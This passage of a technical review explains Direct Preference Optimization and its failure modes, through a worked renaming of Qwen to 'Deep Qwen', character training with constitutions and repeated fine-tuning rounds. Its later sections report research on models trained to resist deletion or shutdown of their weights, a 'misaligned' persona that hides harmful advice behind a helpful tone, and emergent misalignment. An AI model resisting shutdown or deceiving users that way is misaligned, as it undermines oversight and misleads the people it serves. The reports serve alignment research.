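The loss depends on the two log-probabilities only through their difference. In the worked example, with β at 0.1, suppose that training continued until the chosen answer's log-probability was −14 and the rejected answer's was −26. The log-ratios would be −2 and −24, which gives a log-difference of 22, a margin of 2.2 and a loss of 0.105. By this measure, training has gone well. But the chosen answer started at −12, so it is now about seven times less likely than before training. Other end points give the same loss:

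| Final log-probabilities (chosen, rejected) | Probability of the chosen answer | DPO loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −4, −16 | 1 in 55 | 0.105 |
| −14, −26 | 1 in 1.2 million | 0.105 |
| −30, −42 | 1 in 10 trillion | 0.105 |

The weight is also the same in all three rows, so the loss does not favour the first. Before training, the two answers together accounted for about 13.5% of the model's replies to "Who are you?". In the second row they account for less than one in a million, so the model has stopped giving this old introduction without starting to give the new one. Other answers, which the loss for this pair leaves out, have replaced them.

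Kim and colleagues prove a general version. If a policy minimises the DPO loss, so does a policy that multiplies the probabilities of all of a prompt's answers in the data by the same factor, as long as their total stays below one. The new policy can distribute the remaining probability over other answers in any way.

This happens in practice. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports the average log-probabilities as GPT-2 Medium trained on 100 preference pairs for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data).

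| Epoch | Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The chosen and rejected answers both became far less likely, but the gap between them kept widening, so the loss kept improving. Over the last 900 epochs the gap grew at about a fifth of its earlier pace, as expected when the weights on easy pairs approach zero. Training for a thousand epochs on 100 pairs is extreme, but *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) also found that both log-probabilities can fall in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters.

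### Noise contrastive alignment

*Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) used the link to contrastive learning to build two more general methods. The first, InfoNCA, accepts any number of answers to a prompt, each with a numerical score. One softmax turns the scores into target probabilities, another turns the implicit rewards into predicted probabilities, and training moves the predictions towards the targets. InfoNCA becomes DPO when there are two answers and the score temperature is so low that the better one gets all the target probability.

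Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on prompts with up to four answers that GPT-4 had scored. More negatives helped somewhat, raising InfoNCA's AlpacaEval result from 90.7 with two answers to 92.4 with four. But InfoNCA still constrains only the differences between implicit rewards, so chosen answers can become less likely, as they can under DPO.

The second method, NCA, changes that. It considers each answer separately and trains the model to judge whether the answer came from the best policy or from the reference model. For a preference pair with implicit rewards $r_w$ and $r_l$, the loss is

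$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}} = -\log \sigma(r_w) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(-r_w) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(-r_l)$$

The first term raises the chosen answer's implicit reward and the second holds it back. They balance when that reward is log 2, or 0.69, so the reward has a target above its starting value of zero. The NCA loss is 1.07, 1.14 and 2.04 for the three end points with the same DPO loss, so it is lowest for the policy that gives the chosen answer most often.

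Chen and colleagues compared the methods on preference pairs for reasoning tasks, where the chosen answer is often correct. Chosen answers became less likely under DPO and more likely under NCA. The table gives average scores over eight tests of reasoning, coding and mathematics.

| Model | Before | After DPO | After NCA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

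For the smaller model, NCA's advantage over DPO comes almost entirely from three sets of mathematical word problems, and DPO did better on one of the coding tests. Chen and colleagues suggest that NCA does better because it keeps chosen answers likely. This is plausible, but the two losses also differ in how strongly they change each answer's probability, and this comparison can't separate the two effects.

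They recommend NCA for tasks where staying close to the chosen answers is critical, and suggest that DPO may suit tasks such as role-playing, where the data express only relative preferences. The two methods performed about equally on general instructions. NCA scored 7.52 against DPO's 7.34 on one benchmark and 90.31 against 90.60 on another, though NCA had learned from four answers per prompt instead of two. Renaming an assistant resembles both kinds of task. Many tones and phrasings would be acceptable, but only one name is correct, and a wide gap between the new introduction and the old one does not guarantee that the model will use that name.

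## Giving an assistant a new name

*Post-training of LLMs* (2025), a short course from DeepLearning.AI, teaches DPO with a renaming task. Its instructor, Banghua Zhu of the University of Washington, used DPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a half-billion-parameter chat model from Alibaba, to identify itself as "Deep Qwen". The two answers in each training pair differ by little more than one word, so readers can follow the training signal almost token by token.

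### Building pairs by correcting the model's own answers

The questions came from *Identity*, a dataset by mrfakename, which holds about 1,000 short conversations in which a user asks an assistant about its identity. The dataset's replies contain placeholders for a name and a developer, but Zhu didn't use them. He took the last user message from each conversation, let Qwen answer it, and made that answer the rejected one. For the chosen answer, a script copied Qwen's reply and changed "Qwen" to "Deep Qwen". A typical pair would be:

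- rejected: "I'm Qwen, a language model trained by Alibaba Cloud."
- chosen: "I'm Deep Qwen, a language model trained by Alibaba Cloud."

This method, which Zhu calls correction, needs no labellers. The rejected answer is one the model actually gives, so training targets the behaviour the developer wants to remove. The two answers also have the same tone and nearly the same length, and make the same claim about who built the model, so none of those can explain why one is better.

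A script that swaps text can produce flawed preference pairs. If Qwen answered a question without giving its name, the chosen and rejected answers would be identical, so their margin would stay at zero whatever the weights, and the model would learn nothing from the pair. If an answer described Qwen as a family of models, the script would rename the family too. The answer with the new name is also always the preferred one, which makes over-optimisation more likely.

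### Why the system prompt had to change

A system prompt is text before a conversation that gives the assistant standing instructions. Qwen2.5's original system prompt contains the names of the model and its developer. Zhu replaced it with one that only describes a helpful assistant.

If the original system prompt had stayed in place, the model could have copied its name from the prompt, and every chosen answer would have contradicted it. Training would then have taught the model to ignore names in its system prompt, making it harder for developers to name the assistant that way later. The model might also have learned to call itself Deep Qwen only when the original prompt was present.

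System prompts also complicate testing, because some companies that host models add hidden ones that can supply a name or mask the model's own. The paper *who do llms self identify as*, which surveys the names that 190 models give themselves, checked for hidden text by sending a one-token prompt, such as "hi", and looking at how many tokens the host counted. A count above ten suggested that the host had added something, and the survey excluded those hosts.

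### The training run and its result

Zhu tested the model with prompts such as "What is your name?", "Are you ChatGPT?" and a request for its name and organisation. Before training, it replied that it was Qwen and that Alibaba Cloud had trained it. After training on the full set of about 1,000 prompts, it called itself Deep Qwen in all the answers shown. According to Zhu, the developer it named and its general knowledge stayed the same.

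The course exercise trains for one epoch with eight pairs per update. YanCotta's *Post-Training Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), a reimplementation of the course's exercises, sets β to 0.2 and the learning rate to 0.00005. These settings are for a smaller model, SmolLM2-135M-Instruct, so the successful Qwen run may have used different ones.

### Where the training signal begins

The loss covers only the assistant's answers. In Hugging Face's trainer, the loss leaves out the messages that both conversations share, which here are the system prompt and the user's question.

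The answers themselves also start with shared text. Call this opening $s$ (here, "I'm") and the shared ending $u$ (", a language model trained by Alibaba Cloud"). For simplicity, treat "Deep" and "Qwen" as one token each. Like "I am" in the Aster pair, $s$ has the same probability in both answers, so it cancels:

$$\log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} = \log \frac{\pi(\text{Deep} \mid s)}{\pi(\text{Qwen} \mid s)} + \log \pi(\text{Qwen} \mid s, \text{Deep}) + \log \frac{\pi(u \mid s, \text{Deep Qwen})}{\pi(u \mid s, \text{Qwen})}$$

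Every probability here is still conditional on the prompt. The log-difference in the DPO loss is this quantity under the policy minus its value under the reference model.

The gradients from the two copies of the shared ending mostly cancel, but not exactly. The ending follows "Deep Qwen" in one answer and "Qwen" in the other, so the model may give its words slightly different probabilities. The remaining gradient can change the model in unintended ways. Pairs this similar also risk likelihood displacement.

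The name the model gives depends on whether "Deep" or "Qwen" is more likely after "I'm". But the loss can also fall because "Qwen" has become more likely after "Deep". A model trained on text about DeepMind and DeepSeek may at first give "Qwen" only a 1% chance after "I'm Deep". If training raises that to 99%, the log-difference grows by 4.6, and at β = 0.2 the loss drops by about half, from 0.693 to 0.336. The model would still introduce itself as Qwen, because it almost never starts with "I'm Deep".

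At the position where the answers first differ, the upward and downward pushes act on the same set of logits. They cancel for every token except the two in competition, so "Deep" gains exactly as much as "Qwen" loses. Suppose that the model initially gives "Qwen" a 95% chance at this position and "Deep" a chance of 1 in 100,000, and that training moves only these two logits. With β at 0.2, the probabilities would change as follows:

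| Log-difference | DPO loss | Weight on the pair | "Qwen" | "Deep" | Any other token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 95% | 0.001% | 5% |
| 6 | 0.263 | 0.23 | 49% | 0.2% | 51% |
| 10 | 0.127 | 0.12 | 11% | 2.6% | 86% |
| 16 | 0.040 | 0.04 | 0.4% | 37% | 62% |
| 20 | 0.018 | 0.02 | 0.02% | 81% | 18% |

Midway through this run, the model has mostly stopped saying "Qwen" but hasn't yet started saying "Deep". It usually continues with something else, possibly another name. By then the loss is low and the weight has fallen to about a quarter of its starting value or less, so further progress is slow. Real training is messier because it changes shared parameters rather than individual logits, but the example shows how stopping early can leave an assistant with no settled name.

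SFT on the chosen answers would start in almost the same way, raising the logit of "Deep" and lowering mainly that of "Qwen", the most likely alternative. SFT might pass through a similar middle stage, but it keeps pushing "Deep" up at close to full strength until "Deep" is likely, and it also pushes down any other token that has become the most likely. The problem would also be visible in the SFT loss. At a log-difference of 10, the SFT loss on "Deep" alone would still be 3.7, while the DPO loss would be 0.127.

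### Runs that went wrong

Because the full run needs a graphics processor, the course exercise has learners train SmolLM2-135M-Instruct, a 135-million-parameter model, on only 100 pairs. With eight pairs per update, that makes 13 updates. One learner who ran the exercise unchanged reported on the course forum that the model gave a different identity for each prompt (Saurav, *DPO performed on the provided code-lab leads to gibberish result*). Another participant replied that such results were expected with such a small model and so little data.

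The choice of pairs probably made it worse. The exercise uses a ready-made dataset in which the rejected answers are Qwen's replies, so they don't correct SmolLM2's own behaviour. A model that rarely calls itself Qwen gains little from learning to say it less, but this can still lower the loss without making the model much more likely to say "Deep Qwen". According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, DPO typically works by making rejected answers less likely, not by making chosen answers more likely.

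Model size and the amount of data don't fully explain the difference in results. Saurav also trained the half-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 rows and again got gibberish. The other learner used DPO on the same model with about as many examples and got a clean change of name, and cited the choice of hyperparameters (settings such as β and the learning rate) as a key factor.

Zhu warns in the course that DPO can learn a shortcut, for example when chosen answers always contain a few special words that rejected answers never do. Training on such data is fragile and may need much more tuning. His own pairs fit that description, since "Deep" appears in the chosen answers but not in the rejected ones.

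These pairs fit two rules equally well, so the model could learn either that its own name is Deep Qwen or that "Deep" goes before "Qwen" wherever the word appears. Under both rules, it would give the same answer to "What is your name?" Asking which company makes the Qwen models could show which rule it learned, because a model that had learned the broader one would answer that Alibaba makes Deep Qwen.

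### How strong the evidence is

The demonstration shows that DPO can rename a small model, at least for direct questions about its name. The evidence is a few answers from one successful run, and the questions were much like those in the training data. Zhu doesn't compare the result with SFT on the same chosen answers. He says the model's knowledge stayed the same, which is plausible for such a narrow edit, but he doesn't test its knowledge or its other abilities.

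The only comparison with SFT comes from the forum, where the learner who got DPO to work also solved the task with SFT alone and shared the code for both. This is one informal result, but it fits the analysis of the first differing token, where both methods begin by moving probability from "Qwen" to "Deep". The rejected answers may therefore add little for this task.

According to a student's notes, *Post-Training lesson from DeepLearning.AI*, the course ends by listing possible harm to tasks outside the training data as a drawback of SFT, and overfitting as a drawback of DPO. The renaming experiment can't support or refute that comparison. A controlled version would train the same model with both methods on the same chosen answers, repeat each run several times, and then test reworded questions, questions about Qwen as a product, and unrelated tasks. YanCotta's code includes measures of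 identity consistency, safety and mathematical reasoning that could be used for some of these tests.

### What a new self-description does to other behaviour

There are more careful experiments on what happens when training changes how a model describes itself. They use SFT and change more than its name.

In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open-weight models on different accounts of what the word "I" refers to. In one version, the model learned that it is its weights, so it ends when no copy of them exists. In others, it learned to identify with the running process, its model family, its objective or its preferences. Each version used 1,200 question-and-answer dialogues, and a separate model checked that none of them expressed a preference, an intention or a value judgement. Hao and Ho then gave the models hypothetical choices, such as whether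 to approve a plan to delete their weights. The table gives averages over the five models.

| The model learned that it is | Change in rejecting a plan to end that thing | Says an identical deployment is itself | Approves making a copy of itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (original model) | – | under 1% | 15% |
| its weights | +45 points | 70% | 53% |
| its running process | +52 points | 0% | 24% |
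| its model family | +27 points | 39% | 42% |
| its objective | +8 points | 80% | 43% |
| its preferences | +24 points | 83% | 45% |

In 14 of 20 cases, the models became more willing to approve the loss of something they had not learned to identify with, so they did not become more resistant to change in general. A model trained to identify with its weights was more willing than the original to be shut down if an identical copy would take over (74% against 47%), and far less willing if the replacement was an unrelated model (18% against 58%).

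So purely descriptive training changed choices that the training data never mentioned. But the model made those choices by answering multiple-choice questions about hypothetical scenarios, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once, so we don't know how far the effect extends to real actions. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

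We shouldn't expect effects this large from the Deep Qwen pairs, because "Deep Qwen" is only a label, whereas Hao and Ho taught their models when the self persists and when it ends. DPO might well produce similar effects if the chosen answers contained the same definitions and the rejected ones contained the model's usual account of itself. But DPO trains on the contrast between two answers, so the outcome would also depend on what the rejected answers contained, and we can't predict that effect from the SFT results.

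Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, studied the reverse connection, how harmful training affects a model's sense of who it is. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model trained on narrow bad examples, such as risky financial advice, to behave badly on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and two open-weight models on such data and asked each one "Who are you?" 100 times. The original models gave one or two distinct kinds of answer. After the harmful training, most gave many more, and fewer of their answers named the right model or developer, but the answers of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code stayed largely consistent.

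Tagade and colleagues also trained models to tell their own summary of a news article from one written by Claude. Of the preparations they tried before the harmful training, only this one reduced all four measures of misalignment in GPT-4.1. Results for the other two models varied more with the dataset. When used after the harmful training, it cut GPT-4.1's average misalignment score from 0.49 to below 0.1, but so did training on ordinary factual questions. When they assigned the labels "mine" and "not mine" at random, misalignment in the two open-weight models was worse than after harmful training alone. They take this as evidence that a confused identity contributes to misalignment, but training on random labels of any kind could also explain some of the increase.

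The task presented two summaries, one of them correct, and the model learned by SFT to output "1" or "2". Unlike DPO, this training did not directly raise the probability of one summary over the other. We therefore can't predict from these findings whether renaming a model with DPO would make it more or less prone to misalignment.

Asking a model "Who are you?" many times is a useful test however the model was trained, and it would catch the failure that learners saw in SmolLM2. A renamed model should give the same kind of answer nearly every time. Tagade and colleagues counted an answer from their Qwen model as correct if it contained "Qwen" or "Alibaba". The old introduction would also pass that check, so a test of Deep Qwen would have to be based on the full name.

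## Giving an assistant a new character

An assistant's character should show in every conversation, including those about steroids or a neighbour's barking dog, whereas its name comes up in only a few. A script that swaps one word therefore can't produce training pairs for character. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) had a larger model play the character and write the chosen answers. This was the first open version of character training, as AI companies that did similar work had not disclosed their full methods.

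### Turning a character into preference pairs

The process starts with a constitution, here a list of about ten first-person statements. One line for a humorous persona begins "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". Maiya and colleagues wrote constitutions for 11 personas. Eight of the personas, including the sarcastic, remorseful, nonchalant and poetic ones, mainly concern manner. The other three concern values: a "loving" persona, a "flourishing" one that tells hard truths and puts humanity's wellbeing first, and a "misaligned" one that hides harmful advice behind a helpful tone. They trained each persona into three chat models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

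They built the preference pairs in four steps:

1. They wrote several prompts for each line of the constitution, had a language model generate many more, and added general prompts from an existing dataset called LIMA.
2. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered each prompt with the constitution in its system prompt. They also wrote the first words of its private reasoning, so that it began by considering how to express its traits. Its answers became the chosen ones.
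3. The student, which is the model to be trained, answered the same prompts without any instructions. Its answers became the rejected ones.
4. They removed the system prompt and the reasoning, leaving only the user's prompt and the two answers.

Because of the last step, the student has to learn to show the character without instructions in the conversation. As in the Deep Qwen experiment, the rejected answers are the student's own. But the chosen answers now come from a different, larger model, so the two answers differ in more than character.

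Maiya and colleagues trained LoRA adapters using DPO with β at 0.1, on about 6 million tokens per persona. They added a per-token KL penalty to the loss for stability, and an SFT loss, weighted by 0.1, on the chosen answers. The SFT term helps keep the chosen answers likely because, unlike DPO's own upward push, its push doesn't fade as the margin grows.

### Training on the model's own reflections

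In the second stage, the DPO-trained model wrote its own training data. With the constitution in its system prompt, it answered ten prompts asking it to reflect on itself, for example by writing a Wikipedia-style biography or a letter to an earlier version of itself. Maiya and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each prompt and generated 2,000 ten-turn conversations between two copies of the model. They then trained the model on all 12,000 texts with SFT, again leaving out the constitution.

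The aim was to teach details that the constitution doesn't cover. The nonchalant Llama, for example, wrote in its biography that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI", an explanation nobody had given it.

### Did the character change?

Models' descriptions of their own personality are a poor guide to how they come across to people, so Maiya and colleagues measured which traits a model chose. In the system prompt, they gave the model two traits, drawn at random from a list of about 150, and told it to adopt one without saying which. The model then answered an ordinary user's message, and GLM 4.5 Air judged which trait it had picked. They used 25,000 answers to compute an Elo rating for each trait, the kind of rating used to rank chess players.

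Before training, the three models ranked the traits quite differently, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. After training on the loving constitution, the correlation rose to 0.87. The ratings also spread out, so the models had stronger preferences. However, all three models had learned from the same teacher, so they would converge if they imitated it well. The teacher was also the judge, and Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that relying on models as judges may introduce circularity.

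They also found that the ratings of traits opposed to the constitution fell, although the constitutions describe only desired behaviour. They conclude that the models learned the intent of the text as well as its wording. Some of the decline is due to the measure, because Elo ratings are relative and some traits must fall when others rise. It is more informative that arrogance fell under the loving and flourishing constitutions, and remorse fell under the misaligned one.

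### Staying in character

Maiya and colleagues next tested whether a user could talk the model out of its character. They took 500 new prompts and added one of eight instructions, such as to ignore any role-play and respond naturally. They then used a small classifier, trained on answers to prompts without these instructions, to identify which of the 11 personas had produced each answer. They ran the same test on models that got their character from a system prompt or from activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while it writes.

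Models given a character through a system prompt often reverted to the usual helpful assistant. Steering held up much better on Llama and Gemma but did poorly on Qwen. The trained models did best on average, and those trained in both stages did better than those trained with DPO alone.

Maiya and colleagues take this as a sign that the character has become the model's default. But one of the eight instructions asks for the style of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and another asks for a neutral tone. These are reasonable requests, and a model that stays sarcastic is ignoring them. The test can't distinguish a deeply learned character from a reduced willingness to change style on request.

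A second test avoids this problem. The original, untrained model answered a prompt, the user wrote "Tell me more", and the trained model had to continue. The conversation already contained an answer in the original model's style, but no instruction to drop the new character. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which is 1 if it identifies every persona correctly and about 0.09 if it guesses at random.

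| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After the DPO stage | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| After both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

### Coherence and ability

GLM 4.5 Air also compared pairs of answers and picked the more coherent one, given the intended character. Maiya and colleagues kept only the verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the answers.

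| Fully trained model preferred over | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt | 89% | 93% | 57% |
| Activation steering | 78% | 94% | 82% |
| DPO stage only | 77% | 75% | 88% |

The lead over the system prompt on Gemma could be chance, since the standard error is about six points. Maiya and colleagues noticed that Gemma exaggerated its prompted characters less than the other two models did.

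They also ran five standard tests on three of the personas. The table shows the results for TruthfulQA, which covers questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions, and MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

| Model and test | Original | Flourishing | Loving | Misaligned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 45.9 | 42.9 | 45.4 | 34.1 |
| Llama, MMLU | 67.4 | 64.1 | 65.3 | 53.9 |
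| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 54.7 | 47.9 | 47.4 | 35.6 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 74.1 | 74.2 | 74.4 | 73.5 |
| Gemma, TruthfulQA | 43.9 | 44.5 | 46.6 | 35.8 |
| Gemma, MMLU | 60.6 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 56.8 |

All three models scored lower on TruthfulQA with the misaligned persona, and Llama's MMLU score fell by 13.5 points. These drops may reflect the character rather than a loss of knowledge, since the constitution calls for plausible but misleading information and many of the chosen answers were subtly wrong. Maiya and colleagues report no other notable declines. But Qwen lost about seven points on TruthfulQA under both benevolent personas, with a standard error of just over one point.

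### What DPO did and what the SFT stage added

The second-turn test gives the clearest separation. DPO, with its small SFT term, produced most of the change in character, and the reflections raised the F1 score by a further 0.11 to 0.20 and made the answers more coherent. In one published example, the original Llama was asked for a haiku and wrote about snow and moonlight. After the DPO stage of training for humour, it still wrote about snowflakes and winter, and it compared its thoughts to popcorn only after the second stage.

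The second stage also added about 8 million tokens of training to the first 6 million, and Maiya and colleagues didn't test whether more of the same DPO data would have helped as much.

A bigger gap is that they never trained a model with SFT on the teacher's answers alone, so we don't know whether DPO's rejected answers contributed anything, or whether imitating the teacher would have produced the same character. The renaming experiment left the same question open. The trait rankings don't answer it either, because they compare the original models only with models that had been through both stages.

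More recent projects have often left out DPO. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) instilled a constitution through synthetic documents, SFT and reinforcement learning with a judge. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) used on-policy distillation. The student writes the answers and learns to match the token probabilities of a teacher, which is a frozen copy of the same model with the constitution in its system prompt. This removes the difference in style between teacher and student.

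Dhoot and colleagues wanted models that prefer a modest, reliable payment to a small chance of a very large one. They compared their distillation method with DPO trained on 600 pairs of answers to multiple-choice gambles. When they changed the format, such as by hiding the choice inside a larger task, their best Qwen students made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time. Models trained with DPO or either of two kinds of SFT on the gambles did so 46% to 57% of the time. On Gemma models, those three methods did as well as distillation or better. The 90% and 95% figures come from the best of 12 constitutions, which favours distillation. The DPO pairs also showed only one kind of decision, not a character, so the result is better evidence about narrow training data than about the DPO loss.

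SFT experiments suggest that the effects of narrow training data spread to other topics in a fairly regular way. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five models to give unsafe medical advice and found that the rate of unsafe advice on home repairs rose along nearly the same curve in all five. Changing the learning rate or the size of the LoRA adapter moved models along the curve but hardly altered it. Nobody has plotted the equivalent curve for DPO.

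### Do repeated rounds strengthen a trait?

Companies update their assistants repeatedly, often with preferences over answers from earlier versions. If users like a trait slightly, each update could add to it. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, simulated this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.)

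Training began with 100 pairs. The chosen answers expressed a trait, such as a superstitious faith in luck, and the rejected ones came from the original model. In each later round, the previous round's model wrote the chosen answers and the original model wrote the rejected ones. Each round used 40 to 160 pairs. GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly the model showed the trait in its answers to 12 everyday questions.

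The outcome depended on which weights each round started from. When training continued from the previous round's weights, faith in luck and a mystical, effusive manner ("bliss") grew strongly, in some runs to the top of the scale. Misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment hardly at all. When each round restarted from the original model, the traits mostly stayed at the same level. The one exception used a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and its score stopped rising after the second round.

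The DPO loss helps explain this. In the continuing version, Roe and colleagues also replaced the reference model at each round with the latest checkpoint. This reset every margin to zero, so a push that had been fading returned to its starting strength. Nothing in the loss tied the model to the version from several rounds earlier. In the restarting version, the policy could move only as far from the original as one round of training allowed.

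Part of the effect may simply come from more training, since a model that continues for several rounds has had several times as much as one that restarts. The first round was so light that the luck and bliss scores began at about the original model's level, so some of the later growth may be the model finally learning the trait. But when Roe and colleagues trained the restarting version more heavily, using higher learning rates, they got little growth and mostly incoherent models, which suggests that the amount of training doesn't fully explain the effect.

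SFT was much less prone to growth of this kind. Roe and colleagues found a few cases, but only one of 170 attempts to reproduce them with a freshly trained starting model succeeded. Amplified SFT models also tended to become incoherent, and one answered almost entirely in emojis. Most of the DPO models remained coherent according to the judge, though their sentences became very short. Three runs with low β and many pairs lost coherence altogether. Roe and colleagues therefore regard continued DPO as the most worrying of their settings, because the model can drift a long way and still seem to work. They suggest limiting how many rounds build on one another.

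### Several traits at once

A constitution usually asks for several traits, and improving one can weaken another. In *Dual Optimal*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) wanted an assistant with both "dignity" (being trustworthy and not flattering) and the qualities of a "peer" (empathy and creativity). For each prompt, their dataset has one good answer and, for each trait the prompt calls for, a rejected answer that fails only on that trait.

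Ordinary DPO can use these data by averaging the loss over the rejected answers. Wang and colleagues' alternative, Lag-DPO, gives each trait $d$ its own weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_d (1 + \lambda_d)\, \mathcal{L}^{(d)}_{\text{DPO}}$$

After each update, $\lambda_d$ rises if the loss on that trait is above 0.5 and falls if it is below, but never below zero. A loss of 0.5 corresponds to a modest margin of 0.43, so the method increases the weight on a trait until its pairs reach that margin. The table shows scores from a panel of language-model judges, adjusted for how strict each judge is and how hard each question is. One extra point multiplies the odds of meeting a criterion by about 2.7.

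| | No flattery | Trustworthiness | Empathy | Creativity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B, original | −2.8 | −2.5 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary DPO | −4.8 | −6.6 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Lag-DPO | 5.0 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3 4B, original | 1.9 | −2.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary DPO | 15.2 | −3.4 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Lag-DPO | 14.5 | 13.1 | 4.9 | 4.0 |

Ordinary DPO made Llama more creative but much less trustworthy. SFT on the combined data also had mixed effects, making Llama more trustworthy but somewhat less empathetic and creative. Lag-DPO improved all four traits in both models.

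The adaptive weights may not explain all of the improvement. With the published settings and a starting loss of 0.693, $\lambda_d$ rises by only about 0.002 per update, so a trait's weight would take about 500 updates without progress to double. In another run on Qwen, Wang and colleagues made the weights adapt ten times more slowly, which should leave them close to those of ordinary DPO. Yet trustworthiness came out at 4.8, compared with −3.4 for ordinary DPO. When they instead raised the threshold to 0.8, above the starting loss, which in effect switches the weights off, it came out at −4.1. Such large differences between nearly identical methods suggest that results vary a lot from run to run, and the published error bars don't appear to cover that variation. The finding that averaged DPO can sacrifice one trait for another is more secure, since it appeared in both models.

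In an even smaller study, *Behavioral Reprogramming of Open-Weights Models*, Malíčková (2026) tried to make Llama 3.1 8B "Socratic", so that it would answer excuses with questions. After SFT, she applied DPO with 440 pairs in which the chosen answer was a pointed question and the rejected one was long and compliant. Replies shrank from about 95 words to about three. The share containing a question was 21.4% before DPO and had an unweighted average of 21.6% afterwards, ranging from 12% to 32% across kinds of prompt. So the model learned to be brief, but there is no sign that it learned to ask more questions. Malíčková interprets the low rate on crisis prompts as appropriate restraint, but the model's published reply to "I feel like a burden to everyone" was "Who and what?" The study used 18 scenarios in seven languages and had no independent raters, so it supports little beyond the change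 in length.

### Compared with system prompts and steering

A developer can also change a model's character without training. A system prompt takes minutes to write and is easy to edit. Activation steering takes more preparation, because the developer must record the model's activations as it answers in and out of character, compute a steering vector from the difference, and choose which layers to apply it to and how strongly.

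Prompting worked best in the broadest comparison that includes DPO. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making Llama 3.1 8B express emotions such as anger and joy. The table shows representative results for each method.

| Method | Open-ended answers with the right emotion | Right emotion in multiple choice | Coherence (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
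| System prompt with examples | 87% | 100% | 4.3 |
| System prompt, instruction only | 78% | 100% | 4.6 |
| Steering at two middle layers | 75% | 99% | 3.8 |
| SFT | 74% | 47% | 4.3 |
| DPO | 58% | 34% | 3.8 |

DPO's last place is weak evidence against the method. DPO used a different dataset from SFT and ran for 128 training steps, compared with SFT's 2,048. An emotion is also a passing state that one word in a prompt can describe, whereas character training aims to make the model show the character without a prompt.

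Steering suits some characters better than others. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared it with prompting on 50 behaviours, also in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering scored 90.8 out of 100 on personality traits such as extraversion, where prompting scored 87.9, but only 51.4 on public figures such as Marie Curie, where prompting scored 89.1. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can change how a model talks but can't supply facts about a person's life. Average coherence was 49 with steering and about 88 with prompting, although the steering average may include strengths well above the best setting. Maiya and colleagues had to tune the strength by hand, choosing 0.7 for Llama, 4 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma, but used the same training recipe for all three.

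Only Maiya and colleagues gave the same constitutions to all three methods, and training performed best in their comparison. But they tested prompts where they are weakest, when a user tells the model to stop playing a character. Without such interference, a prompt can be more dependable. Dhoot and colleagues found that all four of their models followed a prompted constitution about equally well, whereas distillation worked much better on the two Gemma models than on the two Qwen models.

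## What models pick up from the difference between the two answers

The DPO loss doesn't distinguish between intended and accidental differences between the two answers. Accidental differences are common when different models write the answers, as in the character experiments. If the chosen answers more often have some property, such as a particular length, layout or habit of the model that wrote them, the policy can widen the margin by moving towards it. Developers have used this to improve a model using answers no better than its own, but it can also give a model unintended habits.

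### Learning from two weak answers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the effect in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* by counting the bold section headings in a model's answers. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which used about six headings per answer, on answers with only two or three.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
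| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards the three headings in its data. DPO moved it towards more headings, far past anything in the data, until it turned nearly every word into a heading. When both answers had the same number of headings, almost nothing changed.

The delta learning hypothesis extends this to quality. Under this hypothesis, a preference pair can improve a model even when SFT on the chosen answer would leave the model no better or make it worse, as long as the chosen answer is better than the rejected one in some informative way.

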